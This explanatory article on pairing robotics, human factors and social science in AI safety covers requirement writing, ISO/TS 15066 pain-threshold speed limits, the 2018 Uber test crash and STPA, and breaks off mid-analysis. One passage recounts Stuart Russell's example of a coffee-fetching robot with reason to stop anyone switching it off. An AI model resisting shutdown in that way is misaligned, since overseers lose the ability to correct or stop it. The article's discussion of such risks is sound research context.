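# Combining robotics, human factors and social science in AI safety research

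## The disciplines and what an engineering requirement is

AI safety is research on preventing or reducing harm from AI systems. Much of it is computer science, but some of it pairs engineers with people who study human behaviour, such as psychologists, sociologists, lawyers and ethicists. One question that calls for both is how fast a robot arm may move when it shares a factory bench with a worker and there is no cage between them.

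A roboticist can calculate how quickly a robot arm stops and how hard it hits at a given speed, but finding out how much force is too much requires measurements on people. Somebody also has to watch people work with the arm, because a worker who keeps his hands clear in the first week may not do so after a year without an incident. Law and ethics partly determine how much risk an employer may impose on staff. The engineer still needs a single number to put into the controller.

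### What each discipline studies

Technical alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Its older work is theoretical and concerns what a very capable agent would do with a badly specified goal. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) lists methods for AI safety as a whole, and these are now largely experimental. Researchers score models on benchmarks, attack them as a malicious user would, trace the computations inside them, and retrain them on people's judgements of their answers. They accept proofs, benchmark scores and successful attacks as evidence. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) compares three research communities by what each values and how each reaches agreement. In their reading, AI safety researchers settle questions of risk largely through forecasts by respected technical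 experts, most of whom have little training in social science. This is an interpretation of the literature, not a survey, and it predates the boom in language models.

Roboticists build machines that sense the physical world and move in it. Dean and colleagues point out that technicians operated many of the earliest robots by remote control, so the human operator was part of the design problem from the start. The central method is control theory, the mathematics of steering a system that changes over time. For a robot near people, engineers may use reachability analysis, in which they write equations for how the arm and the person can move, compute every position the two could reach, and choose commands that rule out collisions. Roboticists accept this guarantee as evidence, along with physical tests and a regulator's certificate. The weak point is the person, whom the equations may treat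 as a disturbance, like a gust of wind. If people can lunge faster than the equations allow, the guarantee no longer holds.

Human factors, also called ergonomics, is the study of how people perceive, decide and err when they work with machines, and the use of that knowledge in design. According to IEEE's *Human Factors*, the field grew out of military aviation research in the Second World War, when investigators re-examined accidents that others had blamed on "pilot error". Its practitioners run experiments and simulator trials, analyse tasks and investigate accidents. They trust measured performance, such as reaction times and error counts, more than people's opinions of a machine. The official definition, which the International Ergonomics Association adopted in August 2000 and FEES's *What is ergonomics?* reproduces, gives the field two aims, human well-being and overall system performance.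 These aims can conflict, as when a slower robot arm is better for the worker but reduces output.

The social sciences study how people form beliefs, follow norms, belong to groups and live under institutions, whether or not machines are involved. Their main method is human-subject research, the collection of data directly from people through experiments, surveys, interviews or fieldwork. Their standards of evidence differ a good deal. A survey researcher looks for a sample that represents a population, while an ethnographer may spend a year in one hospital and claim nothing about any other. Lawyers and ethicists mostly argue from statutes, cases and principles, but they also supply rules that a machine may have to follow. The boundary between the social sciences and human factors is blurry, and the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *About HFES* lists sociology among eleven contributing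 fields.

### From a finding about people to a requirement

An engineering requirement is a testable statement of what a system must or must not do. NIST, the US standards institute, quotes an international standard that defines a requirement as a statement that "translates or expresses a need". Engineers usually have to translate the need because someone else first described it in their own terms.

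NASA's *How to Write a Good Requirement*, a checklist for engineers, defines a requirement as a statement that the product "shall" do something, with tolerances and a rationale that lists the assumptions behind it. The statement should specify what the product must achieve and leave open how. The checklist includes "safe" and "fast" in its list of unverifiable words, so "the arm shall be safe" and "the arm shall not move too fast" both fail as requirements. A speed limit in millimetres per second would pass. NASA's *System Engineering Handbook* uses the term "stakeholder expectation" for a need that nobody has yet put in this form. Such an expectation may be qualitative, although a requirement in NASA's usage is always quantitative.

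A finding about people becomes a requirement in five steps. In an invented example, a hospital buys self-driving linen carts, and nurses complain that the carts startle them at blind corners.

1. **Observe.** A psychologist films forty nurses as they meet a cart at a corner, and times how long each takes to step aside after hearing it. The slowest needs 2.1 seconds.
2. **Generalise.** She concludes that people in the corridors need a little over two seconds of warning. Her claim now covers patients and visitors, whom she did not film.
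3. **State a limit or rule.** She and an engineer add a margin and write: "The cart shall sound a tone at least 3 seconds before it reaches a blind corner."
4. **Build.** Engineers mark the blind corners on the cart's map and fit a loudspeaker.
5. **Verify.** Testers send the cart round the corners a thousand times and measure the interval between the tone and the cart's arrival.

Each step can leave something out. The second step left out patients with poor hearing, because it used forty nurses to represent everyone. The original complaint was about being startled, and a loud tone may startle people more than the cart did. The thousand runs would not reveal either problem, because they only test whether the cart meets the requirement, which covers neither. NASA distinguishes verification, which answers "Did I build the product right?", from validation, which answers "Am I building the right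 product?" To validate the cart, the hospital would have to put it back among people and see whether they still get hurt or frightened.

An *acceptance criterion* is the result a system must reach in a test to count as safe enough, such as a tone on time in at least 999 of the thousand runs. Somebody has to decide how many late tones the hospital will accept, because that figure cannot be obtained from the film of the nurses. *Construct validity* is how well a measure captures what its users want to measure. For example, the time nurses take to step aside is a poor measure of danger if they step promptly out of the cart's way and into the path of a bed.

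The written rationale that NASA asks for is a partial remedy. An engineer who later adapts the cart for a ward of elderly patients can see what to check if the requirement includes the note "forty nurses, none with hearing loss". With only the number 3, she has no reason to suspect a problem.

Safety engineers gather requirements, test results and reasoning into a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* adds that the argument must hold for a given operating environment, which for the cart would be one hospital's corridors.

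### Two communities that say "AI safety"

Safety cases are older than most AI safety research. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their formal introduction in Britain to 1965, in the nuclear industry. The engineers who write them have since moved on to autonomous systems, which are machines or programs that choose their own actions for some time without a person directing each one. A separate community, with different founders and concerns, came to call its own work "AI safety".

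*A tale of two research communities* (University of York, 2020), by Francis Rhys Ward, describes safety engineers and a second community that Ward called longtermist. He had worked on the safety engineers' side, at the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, and was about to start a doctorate at Imperial College London on how AI can learn human values. In his account, safety engineers deal with current and near-term machines. They set safety requirements and then gather evidence from testing, verification and expert judgement that the machine meets them. The longtermist community worries about AI that could match or exceed human intelligence, and its classic work treats the goals of powerful systems as a problem in decision theory and game theory. Ward uses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop anyone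 from switching it off, since it cannot fetch coffee once it is off.

Ward thought that safety engineers would gain from thinking about much more capable systems, and that their methods might help with the problems those systems pose. As common ground, he offered a scheme from the AI company DeepMind that divides technical AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. The two fields' vocabularies were far apart, however. In DeepMind's scheme, for example, assurance means monitoring and controlling a system in operation, while for safety engineers it means building up evidence, much of it before operation starts, that a system meets its requirements.

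His post is one person's view from the summer of 2020, when GPT-3 was new. It is better evidence of how the field looked to an insider than of how much the two sides worked together. It is mainly about joining engineers to computer scientists, and it mentions philosophers, lawyers and social scientists only in the closing remarks, as necessary partners on ethics, fairness and privacy. But researchers at OpenAI had published a call for social scientists to work on alignment the year before.

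Harding and Kirk-Giannini find two common definitions of AI safety too narrow. One limits the field to catastrophe from future systems, which excludes work on bias and privacy. The other treats it as a branch of safety engineering, which excludes much philosophy and some governance work. They would include any project that aims to reduce harm from AI, which is the definition at the start of this section. Their practical reason is that a field's boundaries affect who collaborates and whom policymakers treat as experts.

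The communities had some contact before Ward wrote. In 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early centre of the longtermist community, published *David J. Atkinson on autonomous systems*, Muehlhauser's interview about trust in machines. Atkinson, a researcher at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, had a first degree in psychology and had worked on AI for robotic spacecraft. He argued that testing and formal methods catch errors of design and implementation, but that catching these errors is different from ensuring desirable behaviour. An autonomous system also has far too many possible states for anyone to check them all. He therefore asked what people need to believe about a machine when they decide, during operation, whether to rely on it.

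Atkinson's project was about benevolence. A disaster victim who does not trust a rescuer may refuse to cooperate, and nobody knew whether victims would trust a robot. Psychological studies suggested that people judge someone benevolent only if they hold several other beliefs about that person, including that the person has no hidden ill will. Atkinson's team used that belief to derive increasingly specific requirements. They started with a general function, to provide information to the user. The first requirement under it was that the system volunteer important information. The next was that it "shall disclose any disposition that could result in harm" to a person's interests, and the third was that it recognise when its own behaviour could cause such harm. Atkinson wanted every requirement to include a rationale with links to the studies behind it, because he had too often come across requirements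 whose origin nobody could reconstruct.

These sentences only partly meet NASA's checklist for requirements. They use "shall" but give no quantity, and it is hard to see what test would show that a machine had disclosed every harmful disposition. Atkinson acknowledged that verification needed considerable effort and called it premature to make any claims for the quality of the work. Designers who follow the psychological findings also end up with conflicting requirements. People want a trustworthy machine to be predictable, but they judge a helper benevolent only if they think it could have chosen otherwise, and some studies suggested that they begin to credit a machine with choice when its behaviour is complex and somewhat unpredictable. Atkinson planned an experiment on this for that summer, so the interview contains a method and some hypotheses but no results.

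He also said that in many applications the bigger danger was too much trust. Human factors researchers call one form of this *automation complacency*, the decline in a person's monitoring of a machine that usually works. Another form is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Both are a problem for any design that relies on a person to catch the machine's mistakes, because people have less reason to stay alert when they supervise a more reliable machine.

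Since 2024, alignment researchers have borrowed more explicitly from safety engineering, adopting the safety case by name. The UK's AI Security Institute has made it a research agenda, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written it into their safety frameworks. Feakins and colleagues, who write from the perspective of safety engineers, welcome the interest but think alignment researchers have left out much of the method. In established practice, work on a safety case starts at the design stage and continues until the system is retired. In the alignment literature, a safety case mostly supports a decision to release a finished model, on the ground that tests found nothing dangerous. They contrast this with aviation, where an aircraft's safety comes from engineering decisions made throughout its development rather than from completing tests without a crash.

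The analogy is limited because aircraft engineers can draw on settled standards and well-understood physics, and Feakins and colleagues concede that many quantitative methods from their field may not carry over to frontier AI. Their complaint about people and organisations is harder to dismiss, because safety engineering has long included human factors and the culture of the organisation that builds and runs the machine. One influential alignment paper, as they read it, implies that arguments from organisational culture matter only for systems of low capability. Feakins and colleagues suggest instead that a system's safety depends more on the organisation around it as the system becomes more capable and opaque.

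## Pain thresholds and the speed of robots that work beside people

The speed limit for a robot arm that shares a bench with a worker comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016. Factories had traditionally kept industrial robots behind fences. Companies wanted robots that could work alongside staff, mainly for economic reasons, though there was also a safety argument. Workers had often caused accidents by tampering with the guards on conventional robots, partly because the guards blocked their view of the work. But without a fence, the arm could hit someone.

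*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists four ways the specification allows a robot to work with people. The robot can stop when a person comes near, let the person guide it by hand, adjust its speed to keep a safe distance, or limit how hard it can hit them. The last, which engineers call power and force limiting, allows a moving robot to bump into somebody, so the engineer has to know how hard a bump is acceptable.

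German accident insurers had already published provisional limits taken from the literature. These were meant to prevent deep, bleeding wounds, fractures and other lasting damage to the skeleton. A literature review at the University of Mainz then found no systematic, standardised measurements of how much pressure hurts at different points on the body. The insurers' association, DGUV, paid for an experiment to make those measurements.

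### The Mainz experiment

Muttray, Melia and colleagues measured the pain thresholds of 100 healthy volunteers at 29 points from the forehead to the calf for *Kollaborierende Roboter* (2014). The team included physicians, a psychologist and a biostatistician, and engineers at the insurers' research institute built the test machine. Robotics experts on the German standards committee, who would later use the data, helped choose the points before measurement began.

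The machine pressed a square plunger, 14 mm across with rounded edges, against the skin at a right angle. The force rose by 5 newtons (N) a second, or by 2 N a second at the temple, jaw and neck, where the risk or the sensitivity was greater. One newton is roughly the weight of a 100-gram apple. Volunteers pressed a button when the pressure turned into barely noticeable pain, and the plunger withdrew. They did this three times at each point, usually over two days.

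Pain thresholds varied widely between volunteers. The median at the index fingertip of the weaker hand was 58 N, but a tenth of the volunteers stopped at 35 N or less and another tenth tolerated more than 102 N. The median at the jaw muscle was 15 N. Women's thresholds were about a quarter lower than men's, though the gap was wider at the breastbone, where women averaged 26 N and men 43 N.

A standard needs one figure for each point on the body. The Mainz team supplied reference ranges of several widths and left the choice of figure to the standards committee. In *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) report that the pressure limits in ISO/TS 15066 correspond to the 75th percentile. They also describe the specification as forbidding any stress beyond the onset of pain. These two statements are hard to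 reconcile, because three quarters of the volunteers felt pain at pressures below the limit.

The Mainz data also supplied only some of the limits, those for the pressure of a slow squeeze by a fairly narrow object. ISO/TS 15066 sets separate limits for the total force of a blunt contact. Behrens and colleagues say that its drafters estimated these from the literature and regarded them as preliminary. The usual speed calculation starts from these force limits.

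### From a force to a speed

ISO/TS 15066 distinguishes two kinds of contact. In *quasi-static* contact, the robot clamps a body part against something, such as a hand against the bench, and the person cannot pull away. In *transient* contact, the body part is free to recoil. For both the hand and the chest, the force limit is 140 N in quasi-static contact and 280 N in transient contact.

*Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) sets out the route from force to speed. The calculation treats the body part as a spring with stiffness k. Compressing a spring until it pushes back with force F stores this much energy:

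E = F² / 2k

The calculation also assumes a fully inelastic collision, in which the robot and the body part move on together and all the energy of their relative motion goes into the body part. At a relative speed v that energy is ½μv². Here μ is the reduced mass, which combines the mass of the body part, m_H, with the effective mass of the robot, m_R:

1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R

Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permitted speed:

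v = F / √(μk)

The specification takes m_R as half the mass of the robot's moving parts plus its load. An arm with 16 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg load therefore counts as 10 kg. With the specification's values for the body, the results for this arm are:

| | Hand | Chest |
|---|---|---|
| Transient force limit | 280 N | 280 N |
| Stiffness | 75 N/mm | 25 N/mm |
| Mass of body part | 0.6 kg | 40 kg |
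| Reduced mass | 0.57 kg | 8 kg |
| Energy at the limit | 0.52 J | 1.57 J |
| Highest permitted speed | 1.36 m/s | 0.63 m/s |

The chest is softer than the hand and can absorb three times as much energy before the force reaches 280 N. But a hand is light and the robot knocks it aside, while a chest has the mass of the trunk behind it and hardly moves. The reduced mass is fourteen times larger for the chest, which more than offsets its softness, so the chest has the lower speed limit. If the arm could reach either, the engineer has to use that limit.

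A hand trapped against the bench cannot recoil, so its small mass no longer reduces the force of impact. Putting the robot's full 10 kg into the same formula gives a maximum speed of 0.32 m/s, less than a quarter of the speed for a free hand. The robot must also let go, or at least stop pushing, because the force limit falls to 140 N half a second after impact.

### Who the volunteers were

The Mainz volunteers were between 18 and 66 years old, with a median age of 31.5. Forty worked in metal companies, and the rest were students and staff of the university and their acquaintances. The doctors excluded pregnant women, anyone on painkillers or aspirin, and people with chronic pain, clotting disorders, brittle bones or any of many neurological and psychiatric illnesses. They had good medical reasons, but the exclusions made the group less representative of factory workers, many of whom take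 aspirin. DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015) nevertheless calls the group "a representative collective".

Muttray and colleagues concluded, more cautiously, that the thresholds are a safe limit for clamping in healthy people but can't simply be applied to people who are ill. This would matter for a care robot, because many of its users would have failed the Mainz screening. Such a robot also needs rules for its conduct, not only for the force it uses.

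The team also excluded the eyes and larynx from testing because of the medical risk, the female breast because of its sensitivity, and the feet because workers wear safety shoes.

### Pain as a stand-in for injury

Ethics committees would not let researchers press on volunteers until they were injured. Pain is a convenient substitute for injury in such experiments if it reliably comes first. Park, Han and colleagues (2019) state that assumption in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, which reports their experiments on 90 Korean men.

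In the Mainz study, pain mostly served as a warning before injury. The team counted 16 small bruises in 12,047 measurements, in ten people, most of them women. But one 65-year-old woman had a bruise on her pelvis after two presses that she had stopped at 14 N and 19 N, so for her the pain came too late. No bruise appeared after the first press at a point, which suggests that repetition matters. A limit for a single contact therefore does not cover a worker whom the robot nudges forty times a shift.

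The standard-makers answer that robots should not nudge anyone forty times a shift. The main robot safety standard, ISO 10218, requires companies to make contact as unlikely as possible, and the Mainz report treats clamping as an unwanted event that the company must respond to. The limits are for the remaining accidents, which DGUV describes as unpleasant events, not injuries.

Other researchers objected that pain is too strict a criterion. *Fraunhofer IFF Robots Punch People for Research* (Demaitre, 2016) reported that the Fraunhofer institute in Magdeburg thought limits set at the onset of pain would restrict robots too much, and was already hitting volunteers to find alternative limits. Behrens, who works there, and his colleagues later cited early findings that bruising or swelling starts at about three times the load at which pain starts. They asked for a debate on whether future standards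 should allow slight injury, since limits based on pain force robots to move slowly.

This objection is weaker if the existing limits are above the onset of pain. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* tested 40 men and found that pain began below the ISO/TS 15066 limits and reached the maximum they could bear above them. Very few had even minor bruises at that maximum. For healthy men, at least, the limits seem to protect better against injury than against pain.

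### What later experiments found

Behrens and colleagues tested both blows and squeezing on 112 people, whereas the Mainz team tested only squeezing. For the blows, they swung a weighted pendulum at a strapped-down body part, slightly faster each time, until the volunteer said "stop". The weights, 6.5 and 16.5 kg, roughly matched the effective mass of a collaborative robot. Volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so that they would not tense their muscles before the blow. None of the volunteers suffered even a slight injury.

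ISO/TS 15066 sets the transient force limit at twice the clamping limit, an assumption that fits the evidence fairly well. For blunt contact, Behrens and colleagues found an average ratio of 1.8, although it ranged from 1.1 to 2.7 across the body. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* also gives a typical factor of about two.

For a blunt blow to the breastbone, Behrens and colleagues proposed a limit of 110 N, compared with 280 N in the specification. This would reduce the speed at which the same 10 kg robot could approach a person's chest from 0.63 m/s to 0.25 m/s. For the back of the hand they proposed 250 N, which would allow 1.21 m/s, not far below the present figure. The breastbone result comes from only 20 people, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference from the specification. The proposal also assumes a workforce that is 70 per cent male,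 so a limit set for women would probably be lower still.

The Mainz pressures also look too high. Behrens and colleagues repeated that experiment on a control group of eleven, using a plunger of the same shape, and the Mainz figures were on average 2.8 times as high as theirs. On the abdomen, the Mainz 90th percentile was 335 N/cm², but the corresponding force was 47 N, which would produce only about 24 N/cm² if spread evenly over the plunger.

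The plunger may be part of the explanation. The Mainz team first used a round one, but the pressure-sensing film under it crumpled, and volunteers felt the creases as sharp points and stopped too early. The team then switched to a square plunger with the film glued on. Pressure on a square plunger peaks at the edges and corners, but the film had no sensors at the corners, so the team estimated those values by extrapolation. Behrens and colleagues had to fill the same gaps with a different method and could not establish whether their own estimates were right. The Magdeburg results, from eleven people, would be weak evidence alone, but the pressures that Park and colleagues measured on 90 men were much closer to them than to the Mainz results. The pressure limits in ISO/TS 15066 are therefore probably too high.

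### Sharp tools and blows to the face

The speeds in the table hold only for blunt contact. With a narrow object, the pressure limit applies instead, and the permitted force is that limit multiplied by the contact area. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) points out that the permitted speed is then proportional to the contact area, which a gripper, a tool or a sharp workpiece can reduce. The Mainz 75th percentile for the breastbone was 116 N/cm², or 232 N/cm² after doubling for a transient blow. A bracket that touches the chest over 1 cm² would have to slow from 0.63 to 0.52 m/s, and one that touches it over 0.5 cm² would have to slow to 0.26 m/s. ISO/TS 15066 does not allow sharp shapes on the robot's surface, and Behrens and colleagues put the boundary for sharp shapes at about 0.5 cm².

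ISO/TS 15066 gives no transient limit for the skull, forehead and face, so no speed makes a blow to the head acceptable. The engineer has to keep the arm away from heads by other means, such as the layout of the bench. Behrens and colleagues did test blows to the forehead, temple and jaw, and proposed a limit of 70 N for the jaw. Their physicians refused to allow tests on the neck muscle because of the nerves nearby, so they proposed neck limits by multiplying the temple limits by 1.2.

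### Testing a real robot

Testers check an installed robot by driving it into an instrument instead of a person. The instrument has a force sensor behind a spring and a soft pad, which imitate the stiffness of the body part. The test is needed because the formula leaves out much of what a real arm does, including how quickly it detects a collision and brakes.

*Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) compared such measurements with the formula. In transient contacts at 0.2 to 0.7 m/s, no robot exceeded 280 N, including a KUKA Cybertech, an ordinary industrial robot that did not detect or react to the collision. For padded robots, the formula predicted the permitted speeds better once the researchers included the padding's softness. But as with the linen cart, passing the test shows only that a robot meets the 280 N limit, not whether that limit is right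 for a chest.

### The 2025 revision

ISO revised ISO 10218 in 2025. According to IBF Solutions, a machinery safety firm, the content of ISO/TS 15066 moved into Part 2, which covers the complete robot application, including the tool and the workpiece. Part 1 gained a separate class for robots too weak to pose a significant hazard, with lighter control requirements. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* adds that ISO/TS 15066 is due to become a separate standard.

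InMotion's *Cobot Safety* has the clearest statement about the limits, but it is a vendor's guide and therefore weak evidence of what a standard contains. It reports that force and pressure tests became mandatory for robots that rely on power and force limiting, and that the limits did not change. If so, three years after Behrens and colleagues published measured limits, companies now have to prove that their robots meet force limits that were preliminary in 2016.

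## The 2018 Uber test crash and the limits of human supervision

A force limit protects a worker even when they aren't paying attention, but many machines are safe only if a person watches them and steps in when they go wrong. Uber relied on such a person in March 2018, when one of its self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg (KPBS, 2019), in Tempe, Arizona.

The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. It reconstructs the trip from the car's data and a camera that faced the driver's seat. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own sensors and driving software. The software drove an 11-mile mapped loop by itself. A paid operator sat behind the wheel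 to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

Shortly before 10 p.m. on 18 March, the car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) on a dry road with street lighting. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, away from any crosswalk.

### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; label: vehicle | Looking down |
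| 5.2 | Label: unknown object, standing still | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Label: vehicle, standing still | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Label: vehicle, driving along the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Label alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Label: bicycle, standing still | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Label: bicycle, riding along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Label: unknown object, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer round it | Looking down |
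| 1.2 | Label: bicycle, in the car's path; emergency begins, braking suppressed | Looking down |
| 1.0 | Braking still suppressed | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Suppression ends; sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Operator's steering disengages the software | Steers left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The sensors had detected Herzberg in good time, when she was about 350 feet away. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Without those positions, it could not work out that she was moving across the road. It assumed that an unknown object was standing still and that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane, and neither assumption fit a person walking across.

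The software never labelled her a pedestrian. Even that label might not have been enough, because the software did not include crossing outside a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals. It could predict such a crossing only if it tracked the person steadily and kept labelling them a pedestrian. Uber knew that people jaywalk. It had trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies, partly to prepare them for jaywalkers, and the operators told investigators that they met real ones on the test routes. But Uber had not required the software to account for jaywalking.

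### Why the car did not brake

Uber's engineers worried that the car would brake violently for something that wasn't there. They defined an emergency as a situation that required deceleration above 7 m/s², or deceleration that built up faster than 5 m/s³. When the software detected an emergency, it held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the software did not signal that the delay had begun.

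After the second had passed, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed if that would prevent the collision. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. It was designed never to brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

The recorded speeds show how much these limits mattered. The car was doing 43.2 mph, or 19.3 m/s, when the emergency began, and had about 22 metres left. A car that brakes at a constant deceleration a from speed v stops in a distance

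d = v² / 2a

Police tests at the site found that the Volvo could brake at an average of 0.92 g, about 9 m/s². That gives a stopping distance of about 21 metres, so instant full braking might just have saved the pedestrian. At the system's limit of 7 m/s², the distance is 27 metres. The limit of 5 m/s³ on how quickly braking could build up was more restrictive still, because the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², longer than the time left. Braking at once within both limits would have reduced the impact speed only to between 30 and 35 mph. These idealised figures ignore any delay in the brakes.

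The Volvo had its own collision warning and emergency braking, but these shut off whenever Uber's software was driving because their radars used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes weren't designed to prioritize between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in a favourable result and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British test centre, re-enacted the crash on a track with a dummy and a standard XC90. The car either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

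### The operator and the company

Uber's plan therefore depended on the operator. Her phone had been streaming a television show since before the car left the depot. For 34 per cent of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, she was looking down towards where she had put the phone. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the car crashed on its next loop. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet on which operators noted unusual events, but it recorded no input from her near the time of the crash.

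Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road and the other noted anything unusual on a laptop. Uber then installed the tablet, which made note-taking easier, and gave both jobs to one person so it could run more cars. The operator had to look away from the road occasionally to take notes, and had nobody beside her to notice if she picked up a phone.

A camera faced the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the others. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked her videos. She had completed the loop 73 times with the software driving and received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

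The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber contributed by failing to adequately assess risk, oversee its operators and counter automation complacency, and it attributed all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed two other contributing factors, Herzberg's crossing the road while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

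The board asked the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, to require a safety report from every company testing on public roads and to assess those reports, including how each company monitors its operators. Such reports were voluntary, and only 16 companies had submitted one, although 62 held testing permits in California. The board also recommended that Arizona review applications before granting permits, including plans for dealing with inattentive operators, and that the association of state motor vehicle administrators urge other states to do the same. It asked Uber to finish building a safety management system, which sets out who assesses risks and who checks that the controls work.

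In a concurring statement, the board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, also attributed "complacency" to Uber's managers. He said they removed the second person because the tests were going so well. This fits Feakins and colleagues' argument about safety cases, that the organisation around a machine helps keep it safe.

### What researchers had already found

Thirty-five years earlier, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this arrangement and explained why it fails. Lisanne Bainbridge was a psychologist at University College London who wrote mainly about chemical plants and other process industries. She argued that designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, then leave people the tasks they don't know how to automate. Those tasks often include monitoring the machine and taking over when something unusual happens.

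She thought people were badly placed to do either. Skills fade without practice, so an expert who has only watched for a year may have no more skill than a novice when the process behaves strangely and they have to take over. People also need time to understand what is going on. In some plants, manual operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

Bainbridge drew on Norman Mackworth's vigilance studies, published in 1950, to conclude that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer step round a blank dial for two hours and report the rare occasions when it jumped two steps. They missed roughly a sixth of the jumps in the first half-hour and about a quarter after that. "Cannot" is too strong for these figures, since the volunteers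 still caught most of the jumps, but a company could hardly accept a similar miss rate from an operator watching for pedestrians.

She also doubted some obvious remedies. Managers can make operators log readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Uber required operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, but people can also do that without paying attention, and the operator in the crash ignored the rule altogether.

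Later experiments found that people monitor worse when a machine seldom fails. In one that the NTSB cites, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 24 volunteers do a simulated flying task by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when its reliability kept switching between high and low. The effect largely disappeared in a second experiment, where watching the gauges was the only task. Complacency seems to depend on having something else to do, which counts against Uber's decision to merge two jobs.

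The crash supports some of this research better than the rest. Fatigue of attention explains it poorly, because the operator had begun streaming before the drive. Complacency fits better, since she had already completed 73 loops, but Parasuraman's volunteers were trying to do their job and she may not have been. The NTSB described one of her long glances as deliberate distraction and her distraction as a whole as a typical effect of complacency, but it had no way to separate deliberate distraction from complacency. Uber hardly checked its operators and still found 18 others using phones, which makes it more likely that the job itself, and not just her character, was part of the cause.

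### Following a robot that has just failed

An experiment at Georgia Tech suggests that people do not always become more careful after seeing a machine make mistakes, though Uber might have expected its operators to. *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes how Paul Robinette and his colleagues asked 42 volunteers, most of them students, to follow a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a meeting room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. For some volunteers, it went into the wrong room first and drove in circles.

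While each volunteer sat in the room with the door closed, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off the alarm. The robot was waiting outside and pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the signposted door the volunteer had used to come in. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* reports that all 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, although it had just guided half of them badly.

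The team also tested variations with smaller groups. In one, several people followed the robot after an experimenter had told them it was broken. In another, the robot pointed six people towards a dark room with furniture blocking the entrance. According to the Daily Dot, two went in and two more stayed beside the robot.

These results show less than the headline figure suggests. It is not obviously foolish for people to follow a robot that directs them to a back exit when there is smoke in the corridor, and volunteers in a university building may have assumed that nobody would let them come to harm. By contrast, Georgia Tech notes that in simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) used that kind of set-up, in which people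 found their way through a virtual maze and chose whether to let a robot guide them. The team suggested that under time pressure people may treat a robot as an authority. If so, showing trainees a robot's faults in a calm classroom may have little effect on what they do later in an emergency.

### From the crash to a requirement

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed *systems-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) for accidents that can happen when no component has broken. The Tempe crash is a good candidate for STPA because Uber's software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

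An analyst first identifies the loss to prevent, here a pedestrian's death, and the hazard that leads to it, a car on course to hit someone. The analyst then diagrams who controls what and what feedback each controller gets. Uber's managers set rules for the operators, the operators could override the software, and the software controlled the brakes. The managers got little feedback because they seldom watched the videos, and the operator got little because the software suppressed braking without alerting her.

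The analyst then goes through each command and asks when it would be unsafe. A command can be missing when needed, cause harm when given, come at the wrong time, or last too long or not long enough. An analysis of the operator's brake pedal could run as follows.

1. **Unsafe control action.** The operator does not brake when the car is on course to hit a person and the software is not braking.
2. **Scenario.** She is looking at a phone, and nothing tells her to look up.
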